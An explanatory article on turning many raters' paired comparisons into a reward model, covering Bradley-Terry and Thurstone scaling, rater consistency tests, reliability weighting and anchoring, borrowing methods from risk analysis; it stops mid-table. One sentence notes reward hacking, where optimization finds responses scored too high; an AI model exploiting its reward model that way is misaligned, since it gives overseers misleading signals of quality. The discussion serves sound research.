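# Recovering uncertainty in group preference rankings for reward modeling

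## Background: from many people's comparisons to one reward

A reward model is a trained network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number representing how much people prefer that response. Developers use reward models to train language models to write responses that score highly. A reward model's training data are mostly paired comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The comparisons come from many raters, who sometimes disagree.

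Risk analysts face a similar problem when they need to rank hazards or policies with little hard data. They ask a group of experts or stakeholders to compare the items two at a time. Their methods test the raters, put error bars on the resulting scale and recover how preferences vary across the group. Whether these methods would improve a reward model depends on what its single score leaves out.

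### How comparisons become a reward model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers the contractors had written, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking is quicker than judging pairs one by one, since an ordering of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. Those comparisons are not independent, however. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons together.

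The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by a single numerical output. Current practice is similar. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard method still takes the score at the final token of the response, though the labels may now come from a carefully prompted language model as well as from people.

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the Bradley-Terry model as the most common basis. It sets the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal to the difference of their scores:

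$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. (Thurstone's model, of about the same age, uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one.)

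The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices, where $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred, $y^-$ the one the rater rejected and $\theta$ the network's parameters:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

A comparison adds little to the loss when the network already scores the preferred response well above the other, and a lot when it ranks the two in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

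Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 70 choose A. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The best gap would be the same if seven of ten raters had chosen A. The output is a point estimate, with one best-fitting score per response and no measure of spread. The model's predicted 70% describes how labels vary given the scores, not how uncertain the scores are. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the reward is a deterministic function and all the randomness is in the label.

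### How the reward trains the language model

The language model now generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

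where $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler term (KL) measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model has weaknesses, which an unrestrained language model would exploit.

For a fixed reward, the best possible $\pi$ multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. With $\tau = 0.1$, A's lead of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A over B by $(70/30)^{10}$, or about 4,800, so a 70-30 split among raters becomes near certainty in the language model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns of this magnification, in which aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model grow during training. The factor of 4,800 is the same whether the lead comes from ten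 raters or ten thousand.

Some developers leave the language model unchanged, sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Others use direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model but still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption. Any procedure that searches for high scores tends to find responses whose scores are too high. Liu and colleagues treat this problem, known as reward hacking, as one of making decisions with a wrong model.

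### What a utility is

A reward stands in for a utility, a number for how good an item is to one person. The idea rests on axioms of rational preference that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Someone whose preferences obey these axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility, and the utility function is unique except for its zero and its unit. If $u$ describes a person's preferences, so does $cu + d$ for any positive $c$ and any $d$, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. We can say that the gap in utility between A and B is three times the gap between B and C, because that ratio is the same on every scale, but it is meaningless to say that an item has a utility of 6 or is twice as good as another, because those numbers depend on the choice of zero and unit.

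Reward scores have an arbitrary zero too. Adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero. They shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt.

The logistic curve fixes the unit of the scores, so each point added to A's lead over B multiplies the odds that a rater prefers A by $e$, about 2.7. Scores are therefore further apart when raters agree more. A large gap may mean that A is much better than B, or only that nearly everyone finds A slightly better.

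Comparing utilities across people requires a further convention, because each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. *UNIBALANCE* (Cooke, 2008), a guide to software for analysing group preferences, assumes two reference points, "very very good" and "very very bad", that everyone ranks the same way and that enclose all the items under study. Every rater's utilities then run from 0 to 1. Assuming that everyone ranks the two points the same way is mild, but the shared scale also treats the difference between them as equally large for everyone. One rater may care far more about that difference than another, and their comparisons would never reveal it.

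### One utility for the group, or many

Savage's theory covers individuals. Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, see no reason to believe that a group has a utility function at all, and call the search for one "a fool's errand". They argue that two people who disagree about a probability, such as the bias of a coin, can bring their estimates together by tossing it enough times, but no observation will resolve a difference in what they want. On this view, the proper aim is to describe the distribution of utility functions across the group.

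Standard reward modelling assumes the opposite. Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) states the assumption explicitly: "A latent true preference exists." Its method estimates how likely each rater is to give each label, conditional on the true preference, and counts departures from that preference as errors or biases. It would presumably treat a rater with steady but unusual tastes as unreliable.

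The assumption is reasonable for some prompts. If one response contains code that runs and the other contains code that crashes, a rater who prefers the second has probably made a mistake. Halpern and colleagues accept that the standard methods work well where raters largely agree. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their system followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not human preferences in general. The assumption becomes a problem for prompts on which reasonable people want different answers.

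The Bradley-Terry formula is consistent with both views. Cooke uses the same formula and reads the probability as the chance that an expert drawn at random from the population prefers one item to the other. On that reading, the 30 raters who chose B belong to the part of the population that prefers B and made no mistake. The fitted scores are the same under either view. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a score that depends on whom the developer sampled, how the labels were modelled and which loss was used, rather than "a neutral 'human preference'".

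### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the manager of a large canteen wants to know whether diners prefer lentil or chicken soup. The manager asks ten of them, and seven say lentil.

Ten diners is a small sample, so the share among all diners could easily be 50% or 90%. This uncertainty is called *estimation error*. If 700 out of 1,000 had said lentil, the true share would almost certainly be between 65% and 75%.

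Suppose one diner picks lentil soup on Monday and chicken soup on Thursday, perhaps because she finds them about equally good or wasn't paying attention. This inconsistency is *within-rater noise*. Another diner is a vegetarian and always picks lentil, while his neighbour dislikes lentils and always picks chicken. This is *rater disagreement*, and asking more questions will not remove it.

The fourth kind is a *wrong model*. The manager adds fish soup and gives each of the three soups a Bradley-Terry score. If 70% of diners prefer lentil to chicken and 70% prefer chicken to fish, the scores imply that about 84% prefer lentil to fish. If the real share is 55%, no three scores can reproduce all three shares, even though every diner may have a consistent ranking.

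A model can also be wrong because raters interpret the question differently. One diner may take "better" to mean tastier and another to mean healthier. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for "helpful", which one rater may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Their answers then look like disagreement about the same question. Asking everyone twice does not reveal the problem, because each rater interprets the question the same way both times.

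| Kind of uncertainty | Effect of many more comparisons | Data that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | It shrinks | The number of independent comparisons behind each score |
| Within-rater noise | Single answers stay noisy, but averages settle | The same question put twice to the same rater |
| Rater disagreement | It stays, and its size becomes clearer | Several answers from each rater, with the rater's identity |
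| Wrong model | It stays, and becomes easier to detect | Comparisons held back from the fit; interviews about what raters took the question to mean |

Machine learning papers usually divide uncertainty into two categories. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and includes estimation error. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, and often includes both noise and disagreement without separating them. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) instead treats a rater's unreliability as measurement noise and keeps it separate from differences between raters.

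Pooling raters' comparisons hides why they disagree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were alike, that figure would fit a group in which everyone shares the same preference and reports it correctly 84% of the time. It would fit equally well a group in which 84% of raters firmly prefer one response and 16% firmly prefer the other. More careful labelling would reduce disagreement only in the first group. The usual dataset, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, stores only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Without the rater's identity, nobody can tell afterwards which kind of group produced the data.

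### Why risk analysts rank by group judgement

Risk analysts began using paired comparisons because the events they study are rare. In *A Paired Comparison Experiment for Gathering Expert Judgment*, Mazzuchi, Linzey and Brunin (2007) wanted failure rates for aircraft wiring, which depend on vibration, temperature, insulation and ten other factors. These factors combine into 995,328 possible environments, most with little or no failure history. Asking experts for the rates directly does not help much either, because people have no natural feel for a probability of one in a million, as van Dorp points out in lecture slides on expert judgement. But they may well be able to say which of two environments is harsher.

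Analysts have three main tools, which Cooke's software combines. Consistency tests look for noise within each rater's answers, for instance by counting how often a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Scaling models, such as Bradley-Terry, place the items on one scale, and analysts simulate the raters' answers repeatedly to put error bars on it. Probabilistic inversion looks for a distribution of utilities that reproduces the group's preference shares, so it preserves the disagreement among raters. All three can fail to detect a wrong model unless the analyst also checks the fit against data. Neslo and Cooke complain that hardly anyone who models utilities has tried to do this.

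## Collecting comparisons and checking the raters

The question format determines which checks an analyst can run on the answers. Asking every rater about every pair allows the most checks, but $n$ items make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Neslo (2011) wanted to value 729 states of health in *Discrete Decisions with Model Validation using Probabilistic Inversion*, which make 265,356 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, one rater would need about a month of nonstop answering.

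### Cheaper ways to ask

Neslo instead chose 17 of the health states and arranged them in five groups of five, and 19 experts ranked the states within each group. People can rank about seven items at once, according to Neslo. The last two states in each group were also the first two in the next, so every expert ranked four pairs twice. The five rankings cover 46 of the 136 possible pairs. Contradictions can be detected only when an expert reverses a repeated pair, because the items within a single ranking are always in a consistent order.

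Ranking only the extremes takes even less work. In another study that Neslo analysed, 64 experts ranked the five greatest and the five smallest of 30 threats to coastal ecosystems. Their answers don't give the order of the 20 threats in between, which make up 190 of the 435 pairs. No pair comes up twice, so the only check on the experts relies on outside information. For 23 of the 30 threats, some other threat scored at least as high on all five measures of severity, so nobody who judged by those measures should have put any of the 23 first. These 23 threats still received 22% of the first places. Neslo points out that the experts who chose them were not necessarily inconsistent, since they may not have been judging by the five measures.

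An analyst can also ask about only some of the pairs. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listeners comparing 8 to 32 sounds. They recovered the true ranking fastest when each new question paired sounds with similar current scores. Choosing pairs this way would distort a consistency check, though, because raters are least consistent when comparing similar items. Choosing pairs at random avoids this problem. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that the triples of items whose three pairs are all included in the random sample give an unbiased estimate of a rater's inconsistency. However, a random half of the pairs completes only one triple in eight.

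### Ties

Most of the classical tests require the rater to choose one item from each pair. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, quotes a textbook's suggestion that an undecided judge "toss a mental coin". Forcing a choice loses information about the group. Neslo notes that if half the raters choose a red bus and half a blue one, they may have firm and opposite tastes, or none may care about the colour. Forced choices can also make a careful rater look careless, because someone who finds three items equally good and tosses a coin for each pair will produce a cycle one time in four.

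When ties are allowed, a rater may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C, perhaps because two differences too small to notice add up to one that isn't. Kułakowski counts such a triple as inconsistent. Among four items, at most two triples can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be with ties. When all four are, the usual coefficient is −1, although it should never fall below 0. Kułakowski derives the maximum number of inconsistent triples for data with ties, and using that maximum keeps the coefficient from going negative. Cooke's software accepts ties when it fits a model, but Cooke advises against them because they invalidate the tests.

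### Four coefficients on one small data set

Suppose three diners compare four soups, two at a time. Ana's choices follow the order lentil, chicken, fish, tomato. Cleo's follow the order lentil, tomato, chicken, fish. Ben prefers lentil to chicken, chicken to fish, and fish to lentil, and he prefers all three to tomato. The table shows how many other soups each soup beat.

| Rater | Lentil | Chicken | Fish | Tomato | Circular triads | Consistence |
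|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | | |

Ben's lentil, chicken and fish form a *circular triad*, three items whose comparisons run in a circle. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, used the number of circular triads to test a judge. If item $i$ beats $s_i$ others in one rater's answers, that number is

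$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The formula works because every non-circular triple has exactly one item that beats the other two, and the sum counts those triples. For Ben it gives 4 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1.

The *coefficient of consistence* compares $T$ with the largest number possible:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & n \text{ odd} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & n \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

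Four items allow at most two circular triads, so Ben scores 0.5. This is no better than the average score from tossing a coin for every pair. For 17 items the coin-toss average is 0.17, so coefficients from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

The *coefficient of agreement* compares raters with one another. With $E$ raters, of whom $a_{ij}$ prefer $i$ to $j$, it is

$$u = \frac{2\sum_{i \neq j} \binom{a_{ij}}{2}}{\binom{E}{2}\binom{n}{2}} - 1$$

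Without the factor of 2, the fraction is the proportion of cases in which two raters agree about a pair. The diners agree in 12 of 18 cases, so $u$ = 0.33. InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to a $u$ of 0.45.

The *coefficient of concordance* measures how far the group shares one ranking. If $R_i$ is item $i$'s total in the bottom row of the table and $\bar R$ the average total, then

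$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{E^2(n^3-n)}$$

The average total is 4.5, the squared deviations add up to 21, and $W$ = 0.47.

Suppose that the canteen serves only lentil, chicken and fish, and that all three diners answer as Ben does. They agree on every pair, so $u$ = 1. Each soup wins once in each diner's answers, so the totals are equal and $W$ = 0. Each diner's $\zeta$ is also 0. The group agrees perfectly but has no ranking, which is why Cooke reports agreement and concordance separately.

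Asking again would not expose the problem either, since a rater can repeat the same cycle every time. One language model judge can also be more consistent than another but less repeatable. When Pokharel and colleagues had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models compare homeless households and emergency patients by priority, the Llama model's answers contained the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model's rankings changed least from run to run.

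### When to drop a rater

Cooke's software tests whether a rater could have been answering at random. If random answers would produce as few circular triads as the rater's more than 5% of the time, Cooke suggests that the analyst consider dropping the rater. In the software's demonstration data on six policies, one expert fails with a p-value of 0.21.

The test needs enough items. With four items, someone who answers every pair by tossing a coin produces no cycles 37.5% of the time, so even Ana and Cleo would fail. That chance falls to 12% with five items and 2% with six. With six items, a single cycle raises the p-value to 5.1%, so only answers with no cycles pass.

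With many items the test becomes very lenient. For more than seven, Cooke uses an approximation of Kendall's, in which

$$\chi^2 = \frac{8}{n-4}\left[\frac{1}{4}\binom{n}{3} - T + \frac{1}{2}\right] + d, \qquad d = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{(n-4)^2}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom if the answers are random. Large values mean fewer cycles than coin-tossing would give. A rater of 17 items could produce about 150 circular triads, out of a possible 204, and still pass. Passing shows only that the answers contain some signal.

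Raters can also fail the check for different reasons. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where to put labels on maps, lists incompetence, lapses of attention and items that are too alike as possible reasons for cycles. If the items are too alike, most raters should show cycles, and the analyst should change the items.

Neslo could not count cycles in the health-state study and kept only the experts who never reversed a repeated pair. An expert answering at random would pass that test one time in 16. An expert who repeats each answer 90% of the time would fail it about a third of the time, so if all 19 experts were that reliable, we would expect 12 or 13 to pass. Thirteen did, so the six Neslo dropped may have been as reliable as the rest.

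Dropping raters can also misrepresent the group. People with mild preferences reverse themselves more often than people with strong ones, so the remaining raters will look more decided than the population.

These tests at least compare raters with themselves rather than with each other. Unlike the other two diners, Cleo prefers tomato soup to chicken and fish, but her answers are perfectly consistent. Dropping her for disagreeing would remove the disagreement that the study is meant to measure. But the tests miss consistent bias, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, so a rater who always picks the longer response will pass.

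### Estimating reliability instead

Rather than dropping raters, an analyst can give them different weights. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a quality $q_r$ between 0 and 1 for each rater $r$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(r \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = q_r\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-q_r)\,\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $s_i$ is item $i$'s score, and rater $r$ follows the model with probability $q_r$ and otherwise guesses. If the scores imply that one item is preferred 88% of the time, a rater with $q_r$ = 0.5 will choose it 69% of the time. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each answer is to be a guess and updating the scores $s_i$ and rater qualities $q_r$.

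Aczel and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of 28 image-compression models, resampling the raters 10,000 times. With raters who had not passed a vision and display check, the method ranked the official winner first in 61% of the samples, compared with 24% for a Bradley-Terry model that did not account for rater quality and 32% for an older method that did. With screened raters, all three methods ranked the winner first in at least 97% of the samples. Agreement with the whole official ranking hardly differed between methods, even for the unscreened raters. Two of the three authors worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation, and the company paid for the data.

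The model can mistake disagreement for low quality, because a rater's $q_r$ rises when their answers match the scores, and the scores come mostly from the other raters. Some of the unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. Guessing would give about half, so a rater who falls well below that over many comparisons has probably seen a difference and preferred the other image, or misunderstood the question. The model can only set such a rater's quality near zero. This may do little harm for image compression, where people can mostly see the same defects, but on a prompt that divides people, the model would largely ignore the minority's preferences. Aczel and colleagues measured success against a reference ranking, so their results would not reveal this problem.

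Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, look for the single ranking that matches as many of the raters' own orderings as possible. Their method has no reliability parameter, handles ties, and lets raters differ greatly in how clearly they distinguish the items. But to prove that it finds the right ranking, they still assume that every rater is more likely than not to put any two items in an order that is the same for all raters.

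Asking raters the same question twice measures their reliability without comparing them to anyone else. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this on responses that draw on what a chatbot remembers about its user. Ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every answer had the same chance of matching the rater's settled preference, a 68% repeat rate would put that chance at 80%. With so few comparisons, the true repeat rate could be from about 57% to 79%. Even so, this much within-rater noise would make people with identical tastes appear to disagree often.

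### What reward-model data allow

Most preference data for reward models have one label per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed the share of raters who preferred each response, but most comparisons in one of its four data sets had only one rater each, so only a small part of that set was usable. Another of the four used reward models in place of human raters.

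MultiPref is among the best public datasets. It has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from crowdworkers. It identifies its 227 raters, which let *ResponseRank* (2025) group the comparisons by rater. For training, however, that study kept one randomly chosen label per pair to imitate ordinary data. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, who scored each response from 1 to 5. Its original release left out the examples with high disagreement, which made raters appear to agree more than they did.

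*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) obtained and released the individual labels for both sets. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who found it significantly better than the other.

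To find out why, three of the researchers classified 50 disagreements from each set. Length was a factor in about 40% of them and an ambiguous prompt in about 20%. Errors in a response contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. The classification shows that reasonable people could differ over these pairs, but the researchers inferred the reasons from the responses, and nobody asked the raters again. A rater torn between a long answer and a short one might well choose differently the next day. Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that some labels reflect no preference at all, in which case there is no reason to ask how to combine them.

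Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which used three raters per pair, better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. But even with a structured protocol, annotation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept turning up pairs that trained people could not decide with confidence. Many of these pairs should be labeled as ties, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference data sets seldom allow them. MultiPref allows ties, which make up 26% of its labels, but *ResponseRank* discarded them.

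Even several labels per pair are not enough for the consistency tests. MultiPref has two responses per prompt, so no rater can produce a cycle. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Where cycles can occur, developers may remove them. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, treats a cycle as a sign of conflicting labels and merges the responses involved into one group. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but anyone who receives only the cleaned version cannot tell how consistent the original labels were.

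| Check | Data it needs | With one label per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Circular triads | One rater's separate choices among three or more responses to a prompt (six or more for the coin-tossing test) | Possible only if one rater labels all the pairs for a prompt |
| Repeatability | The same pair put twice to the same rater | Impossible |
| Coefficient of agreement | Two or more raters on the same pair | Impossible |
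| Coefficient of concordance | Two or more raters on the same full set of responses | Impossible |
| Reliability model | Rater identities and many labels from each rater | Possible, but it measures conformity with the other raters |

A developer could run the missing checks with about 2% more labelling. In a data set of 100,000 pairs, this would mean showing 1,000 pairs to the original rater again after a few days and also to a second rater. Each agreement rate would then have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If raters agree with themselves much more often than with each other, the gap comes from lasting differences between them. If the two rates are close, most of the disagreement is within-rater noise.

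## Fitting one scale and putting error bars on it

After deciding whose comparisons to use, an analyst turns them into a score for each item. Risk analysts also calculate how much the scores would vary if they repeated the study with new raters.

### Thurstone's law

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone modeled a person who compares the same two items many times and doesn't always give the same answer. He assumed that an item's perceived value varies from one occasion to the next. The perceived value $X_i$ of item $i$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the person prefers $i$ to $j$ whenever $X_i > X_j$.

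The difference $X_i - X_j$ is then normal too, with mean $\mu_i - \mu_j$ and standard deviation

$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two perceived values. It is positive if, for example, a generous mood makes both items look better. The person prefers $i$ with probability $p_{ij} = \Phi\big((\mu_i - \mu_j)/\sigma_{ij}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turning this round gives Thurstone's law:

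$$\mu_i - \mu_j = \Phi^{-1}(p_{ij})\,\sigma_{ij}$$

If $i$ wins 84% of the comparisons, its mean lies about one $\sigma_{ij}$ above the mean of $j$.

The law cannot be solved as it stands because it has more unknowns than equations. Each pair of items gives one equation but also adds an unknown correlation. The $n$ means and $n$ standard deviations are also unknown, though two of these values can be fixed because the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Four soups give six equations and 12 unknowns, and adding soups increases the shortfall.

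Thurstone therefore described five cases, most of which add assumptions to the one before. With a single correlation for all pairs, five items are enough, since they give ten equations for nine unknowns. Cooke's software for risk analysts offers two simpler versions. Its case B assumes a common correlation and standard deviations that differ only slightly. In that case $\sigma_{ij}$ is nearly proportional to $\sigma_i + \sigma_j$, and a suitable choice of unit removes the constant:

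$$\mu_i - \mu_j = \Phi^{-1}(p_{ij})\,(\sigma_i + \sigma_j)$$

Case C assumes that $\sigma_{ij}$ is the same for every pair, and takes it as the unit:

$$\mu_i - \mu_j = \Phi^{-1}(p_{ij})$$

Four soups now give six equations for three unknowns. The equations rarely agree exactly, so the software finds the scores that minimize the sum of squared errors.

Case C corresponds to Thurstone's Case V, which Thurstone recommended only for coarse scaling and warned against assuming without an experimental test. Thurstone also pointed out that the equations are not equally reliable. His formula gives a pair that splits 55 to 45 about nine times the weight of a pair that splits 99 to 1, because near 100% a small change in the share changes $\Phi^{-1}$ a lot. If the raters are unanimous, $\Phi^{-1}$ is infinite and the equation is useless.

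The law first described the noise in one person's judgments. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each rater judges each pair once, so $\sigma_i$ now also includes disagreement between raters. He thought this safe unless some raters favoured a feature of the items that others disliked. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* uses the same Case V on a subject where a group might well be split.

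### Fitting Bradley-Terry scores

Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve usually fits much like Thurstone's normal one. A 60% preference share means a gap of 0.253 in case C and 0.405 in Bradley-Terry, and a 90% share means gaps of 1.28 and 2.20. The Bradley-Terry gap is 1.6 times as large at 60% and 1.7 times as large at 90%, so the scales differ mainly in their unit unless one item nearly always wins.

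Analysts usually fit Bradley-Terry by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable. If we write $V_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is item $i$'s score, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $V_i/(V_i+V_j)$. At the best fit, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number $w_i$:

$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}\,\frac{V_i}{V_i + V_j}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the number of times raters compared $i$ with $j$. A simple algorithm starts with every $V_i$ at 1 and repeatedly replaces it with

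$$V_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}/(V_i + V_j)}$$

In the earlier example, three diners compared four soups, and lentil won eight of its nine comparisons. The first step raises lentil's $V$ from 1 to 8/4.5, or 1.78. With tomato's score set to 0, the algorithm converges to scores of 2.77 for lentil, 1.28 for chicken and 0.44 for fish. The fit reproduces each soup's total wins but not the result for each pair. All three diners preferred lentil to chicken, but the model gives that preference a probability of 82%. Two of the three preferred lentil to fish, and the model gives that a probability of 91%.

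The scores are finite only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has an item that beats some item in the other. If Ben had not preferred fish to lentil, lentil would have won every comparison, and the algorithm would have kept raising its score forever. Most reward-model data fail this condition badly, because when a prompt has two responses and one label, one response always wins. A reward network can still give such responses moderate scores because it shares its parameters across all prompts, so its estimation error has to be measured with other methods.

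### Two components race to fail

Engineers have another way to read the same formula. Suppose two components fail at random, at constant rates $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$. The chance that $i$ fails first is the chance that it fails at time $t$ while $j$ is still working, added up over all times:

$$P(i \text{ fails first}) = \int_0^\infty \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\, e^{-\lambda_j t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

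This is Bradley-Terry with failure rates in place of $V$, so if experts name the component that would fail first, the fitted values are relative failure rates. A component that fails at three times the rate of another fails first 75% of the time.

Cooke prints this formula with $\lambda_j$ on top, which would give 25%. Mazzuchi and colleagues print it correctly. Cooke's version is the chance that $i$ *outlasts* $j$. The two are easy to confuse because Bradley-Terry also follows from a contest in which the longer-lived item wins. In that contest, $V$ is an average lifetime, the reciprocal of a failure rate. Cooke describes the failure model as computationally identical to Bradley-Terry, so the error may be only in the guide. Anyone who programmed the printed formula would get the reciprocal of every rate and so rank the most dangerous component as the safest.

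The race is an odd description of expert judgement, though. Cooke assumes that each expert runs a mental experiment and reports which component failed first. If one component's failure rate were three times the other's, experts would name the riskier component 75% of the time. But an expert who knew the ratio would name that component every time, and if every expert knew it, the fitted ratio would be infinite. The method infers the ratio from how often the experts disagree, and their disagreements need not reflect how the components actually fail.

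### Anchoring the scale

Comparisons give only relative values. Multiplying every failure rate by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so to recover the actual rates the analyst needs at least one item whose rate is known from other evidence. If component A fails once in 10,000 hours and the fit gives B twice A's rate, B fails once in 5,000 hours. A Thurstone scale has an arbitrary unit as well as an arbitrary zero, so it needs two known items.

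*Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (1984), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows how much the choice of anchors matters. To estimate the probabilities of operator errors in boiling water reactors, Comer, Seaver and colleagues asked 19 certified instructors, with an average of 11 years' experience, to compare 35 tasks in two sets. They scaled the answers by Thurstone's method and assumed that the logarithm of an error's probability is a straight-line function of its scale value. To fix the line, they used two or four tasks with known probabilities as anchors.

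Suppose one anchor has a scale value of 2 and a probability of 0.01, and another has a scale value of 0 and a probability of 0.001. A task at −2 then gets 0.0001. If the second anchor's probability were 0.002 instead, the task at −2 would get 0.0004. Anchors with similar probabilities therefore bring all the other estimates closer together. This seems to have happened when Comer and colleagues took their anchors from simulator experiments, which covered only a narrow range of probabilities.

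The instructors also estimated each probability directly. For one set of tasks, paired comparisons with four anchors agreed with the direct estimates to within a factor of ten on all but one task. Some agreement was to be expected, because the anchors were direct estimates and the same instructors made both sets of judgements. Comer and colleagues concluded that direct estimation was preferable, but they had no record of actual error rates to test either method against. Direct estimation was quicker, since an instructor could estimate all 35 probabilities in the time it took to make about 100 comparisons.

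The aircraft wiring study had a single anchor. Mazzuchi and colleagues asked 14 experts to compare 15 wiring environments in all 105 possible pairs and say which one in each pair would produce a failure sooner. The experts did this once for broken wires and once for short circuits. After the consistency test, nine experts remained for broken wires and 11 for short circuits. The table gives some of the results for broken wires, with the 15 rates scaled to add up to 1.

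| Environment | Lower bound | Relative failure rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: unsealed splices | 0.150 | 0.265 | 0.420 |
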